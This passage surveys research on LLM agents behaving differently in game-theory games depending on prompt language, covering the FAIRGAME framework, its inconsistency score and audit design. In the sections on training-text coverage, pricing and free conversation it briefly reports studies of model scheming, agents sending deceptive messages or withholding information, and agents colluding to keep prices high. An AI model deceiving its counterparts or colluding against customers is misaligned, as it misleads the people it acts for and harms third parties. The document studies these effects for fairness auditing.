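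The template fault shows that translation can go wrong even after a native speaker has edited the text. FAIRGAME has one template per language for each game, so every comparison between languages also compares two particular wordings. Testing several independent translations into each language would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. Translation is unlikely to explain all of it, however, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 were given the same Vietnamese text and their results shifted in opposite directions from their English ones.

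Some models also seem to have misunderstood the game. Huynh and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with penalties of 1 or less, seemed to be trying to maximise its penalties. In the 2026 games, Qwen3 agents instructed to be selfish cooperated in 80% of their choices, while those instructed to be cooperative did so in only 7%. Han and colleagues think this is most likely because the story does not make clear whether a "cooperative" prisoner cooperates with the accomplice or the interrogators.

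The faulty templates cannot account for this reversal. Even if they had completely reversed Qwen3's play in Arabic and Chinese, selfish agents in the other three languages must still have cooperated at least 66% of the time, and cooperative agents at most 12%, to produce the overall averages. If the instruction is ambiguous even in English, its translations may be ambiguous to different degrees, which alone could produce a language difference.

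The simplest test of comprehension would be to ask each agent, before it plays, what penalty follows from each pair of choices. Han and colleagues confirmed that the software scored the games correctly but note that this does not test whether the models understood the games.

Another test would be to let the agent translate the prompt before it chooses. *No One Fits All* (2026) gives reason to expect this to help in some languages. It describes a classifier that learned when a model should translate an exam question before answering it. Translation helped most in languages with little training text, even though translations into and out of those languages tended to be worse. If translating first made an agent's play in Vietnamese more like its play in English, poor comprehension would be a good explanation for the original gap.

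However, the amount of training text in a language is not a simple predictor of how models play these games. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) links scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, to languages with a smaller share of the training text. The experiments used Qwen3 models in six languages, with English and Chinese classed as well covered and Arabic and Vietnamese among the less covered. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a larger Qwen3 model cooperated as often in Vietnamese as in English and Chinese.

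The cultural explanation is the hardest to test and the most easily overused. In their appendix, Huynh and colleagues attribute defection in English to individualist writing and cooperation in Vietnamese to community-oriented norms. But in their main text, Vietnamese is one of the two languages most prone to defection, and they again suggest cultural influences from the training data. Because the same explanation is applied to opposite results in Vietnamese, neither result supports it. It also doesn't easily explain why Claude and Grok behave differently in Vietnamese, unless the two models learned different norms from Vietnamese text or their later training changed how they apply those norms.

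One way to isolate culture would be to keep the prompt in English and tell the agents that they are Vietnamese. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) suggests that this would be an imperfect substitute for prompting in Vietnamese. It compared the two methods in 12 languages, with 600 questions that asked for interpersonal advice, and found that assigned personas and language affected the answers differently. The effects also varied substantially between models. If agents with a Vietnamese persona played like other agents prompted in English, culture would become a less likely explanation, but cultural norms might still surface only when the model reads and writes Vietnamese.

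## What the findings mean for deploying agents in several languages

Whatever their cause, the language differences could matter wherever LLM agents act for people who speak different languages. Buscemi and colleagues argue that biases arising between agents already appear in automated dispute resolution, pricing and supply-chain negotiation. In the FAIRGAME paper, LIST and its partners warn that hidden biases in such uses may lead to unjust decisions, favour some groups and distort competition. They argue that agents play differently in different languages and that organisations use such agents for decisions that affect people, so speakers of some languages may get worse outcomes.

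### From different play to worse outcomes

The 2026 games support the claim that play differs by language, but the pattern for one model may not hold for another. With the original penalties, Han and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 44% of its choices in English and 26% in Vietnamese, while Grok 4.20 cooperated in 88% in English and 99% in Vietnamese. A company that switched from one model to the other could reverse which users got the more cooperative agent, even if it kept the same prompts.

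There is less evidence that such biases already affect people. Buscemi and colleagues cite an article on the ethics of AI in family disputes and another on AI in negotiation, but they describe no deployed agent whose behaviour changed with the language. The agents in *The Language of Bargaining* negotiated over resources, which is closer to these uses, but the language changed how much they traded without putting either side at a disadvantage.

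Whether users get worse outcomes also depends on who gains when an agent cooperates. In the 2026 games, an agent's score had almost no correlation with its own cooperation (−0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a very strong one with its opponent's (0.916). An agent that cooperates readily in Vietnamese therefore mainly benefits whoever it is dealing with. Its own user gains if the other agent cooperates in return, and loses if it takes advantage, as selfish agents did in the mixed pairs of February 2025.

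Cooperation between agents may also hurt people outside the game. If two competing sellers let agents set their prices, the agents could cooperate by keeping both prices high, and customers would be better off in the language where the agents "defect".

Equal outcomes are not a reliable sign of fairness either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents receive different penalties only when one defects and the other cooperates. Han and colleagues found nearly equal penalties both in pairs that mostly cooperated and in pairs that mostly defected. An auditor who checked only for equality would rate two agents that defected in every round as perfectly fair.

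### Two kinds of unfairness

A language difference can be unfair in two ways. Speakers of one language may get worse results than speakers of another, even though each group deals only with its own members. For example, a mediation service might settle fewer disputes in Vietnamese than in English. Or one side in a negotiation may be at a disadvantage because the two sides use different languages.

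Both agents in each of the group's games read the same language, so the experiments bear only on unfairness between separate groups. The July 2025 total of 4,320 Prisoner's Dilemma games is consistent with three languages, but not with the six possible pairings of them. Huynh and colleagues likewise describe FAIRGAME as creating games for each combination of model, language and personality. The software could probably run mixed-language games, since its published algorithm picks each agent's template according to that agent's language.

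Results from single-language games could be misleading about mixed ones. Suppose that two agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 keep to the cooperation rates above (44% in English and 26% in Vietnamese) whatever the other does. In a mixed pair, the English agent then cooperates while the Vietnamese one defects in 0.44 × 0.74 = 33% of rounds, and the reverse happens in only 0.56 × 0.26 = 15%. With the conventional penalties, the averages per round are:

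| Pair | Penalty of an agent prompted in English | Penalty of an agent prompted in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Both in English | 4.7 | – |
| Both in Vietnamese | – | 5.3 |
| One in each language | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Vietnamese speakers do worse than English speakers when each group interacts only with its own members, but better when the two groups interact with each other. This illustration is not a forecast, because real agents react to each other. Han and colleagues did find that an agent's previous choice predicted its next one better than its opponent's previous choice did, though only modestly better for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents that could also exchange messages would have to understand each other's language or agree on a common one, which none of these experiments covers.

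### The cross-language inconsistency score

LIST and its partners proposed their scoring system partly to help developers choose a model for strategic uses. Its score for cross-language inconsistency takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each personality pairing, and separately for games of known and unknown length, average the results over the rounds in each language.
2. Take the variance of these averages across languages (the mean squared distance from their overall average).
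3. Average the variances over the pairings and the two states of knowledge.
4. Divide by the maximum, apparently the highest value among the models compared, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

The following penalties are invented, and for simplicity they cover two pairings and only games of known length:

| Model and pairing | English | Arabic | Vietnamese | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, cooperative pair | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 |
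| Model X, selfish pair | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Model Y, cooperative pair | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2.67 |
| Model Y, selfish pair | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 |

The average variance is 0.33 for Model X and 1.67 for Model Y. Dividing both by 1.67 gives Model X a score of 0.2 and Model Y a score of 1.

LIST and its partners describe the score as a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, but their formula uses the variance. With standard deviations, Model X would score 0.33 instead of 0.2.

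Dividing by the maximum also makes each score depend on the other models in the comparison. Adding a third model with an average variance of 3.33 would lower Model Y's score from 1 to 0.5, even though Model Y's play had not changed. A score of 0.2 therefore cannot serve as a fixed safety limit.

The score also does not show which language did worst or separate real differences from chance. A model that plays alike in every language would still score above zero, because averages from a limited number of games always differ a little. A score from one game also may not carry over to another. Mistral Large was the least consistent model across languages in February 2025, yet it showed almost no language difference in the later public goods game.

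### How far simple games predict deployed systems

Deployed agents rarely face a choice between two labelled options with the penalties written out. They may also spend longer on each decision. In the 2026 games, the models wrote an average of about two tokens (short pieces of text) per decision, so they didn't write out any reasoning. Language might matter more or less to an agent that reasons first, perhaps in a different language from the prompt.

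The number of agents also matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents are drawn at random from a group and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To study large groups, the researchers recorded the probability of each choice for four models and used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

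Agents running on GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of the runs that reached agreement. The share rose to 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of a hundred and nearly 100% in groups of a thousand. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

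A difference between prompt languages that is too small to notice with two agents might therefore become decisive in a market with hundreds of them, or it might disappear. Flint and colleagues did not compare prompt languages, and each of their groups consisted of copies of one model, so their results cannot show which is more likely. They do show that a test with two agents does not reliably predict what a large group will do.

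Free conversation causes a different problem for testing. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents running on GPT-5.4 in a simulation where they gathered resources, pursued goals set by a story and talked freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Even when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when their goals competed. But the competing agents talked less and hoarded resources. In 61% to 93% of the rounds where agents had planned to deceive, they withheld information instead of sending a deceptive message.

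FAIRGAME's message condition cannot fully capture this behaviour because it requires every agent to send a message before every choice. An agent can still leave something out of its message, but counting characters or frequent words would not reveal the omission. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that if agents were more secretive in one language than in another, an audit that classified only the messages they sent could miss the difference.

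### What an audit before deployment would need

Testing of this kind is part of LIST's work. According to LIST's *AI Readiness and Assessment*, Buscemi and Castignani's research group works on detecting and reducing bias, evaluation based on legislation, and technical components for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

In the chatbot version of FAIRGAME, LIST varies the identities, personalities, goals and requests of the simulated users. Language is not among these variables but would be a natural addition, because a company could give its chatbot the same requests in each language and compare the scores. Because the simulated users are also AI-generated, a low score in Vietnamese could be due to the user's behaviour rather than the chatbot's. Human testers or fixed scripts would help distinguish between these causes.

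The table below separates what the authors recommend, what they did in their own experiments, and what follows from the evidence. The recommendations on languages and messages are Buscemi and colleagues' proposals for future research. Han and colleagues made the other two recommendations.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| More languages, especially those with little training text | Authors' recommendation |
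| Analysis of what the messages mean | Authors' recommendation |
| Payoffs of several sizes | Authors' recommendation |
| A check that personality or role instructions work as intended | Authors' recommendation |
| Translations edited by native speakers | Authors' practice |
| Play with and without messages | Authors' practice |
| The actual model, task and languages | Follows from the evidence |
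| Several paraphrases in each language | Follows from the evidence |
| Negotiations between agents using different languages | Follows from the evidence |
| Realistic group sizes and the option to stay silent | Follows from the evidence |

An auditor could compare the gap between languages with the gaps between paraphrases of the prompt in each language. Suppose an agent cooperates 18 percentage points less in Vietnamese than in English. If five English versions of the same prompt differ from each other by 20 points, the wording alone could explain the gap. If they differ by only 3 points, and the Vietnamese versions do too, the gap is much more likely to come from the language. Native speakers should also check that every version states the same goal, which FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese templates did not.

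Payoff size needs attention because it can change with the language. A Vietnamese service will probably quote prices in dong, and one euro is worth tens of thousands of dong. An auditor who translated the words but kept the amounts in euros would miss any effect of the larger numbers.

Payoff size can reverse the effect of an instruction. At the eight larger payoff scales in the 2026 games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 percentage points more when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. At the two smallest scales, it cooperated 22 points less. A company could therefore write "be cooperative" in every language and get the opposite of what it wanted in some of them.

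Silent games are cheap to run, at least with small models. A set of 2,000 games cost Han and colleagues between $3.68 and $67 per model, and the whole study cost less than $160. Messages, written reasoning and larger models would raise the price, but testing five paraphrases per language should be affordable for most companies deploying such agents. They would need to repeat the test when the model changes and record which version they tested, because a provider can switch an undated model name to a new version.
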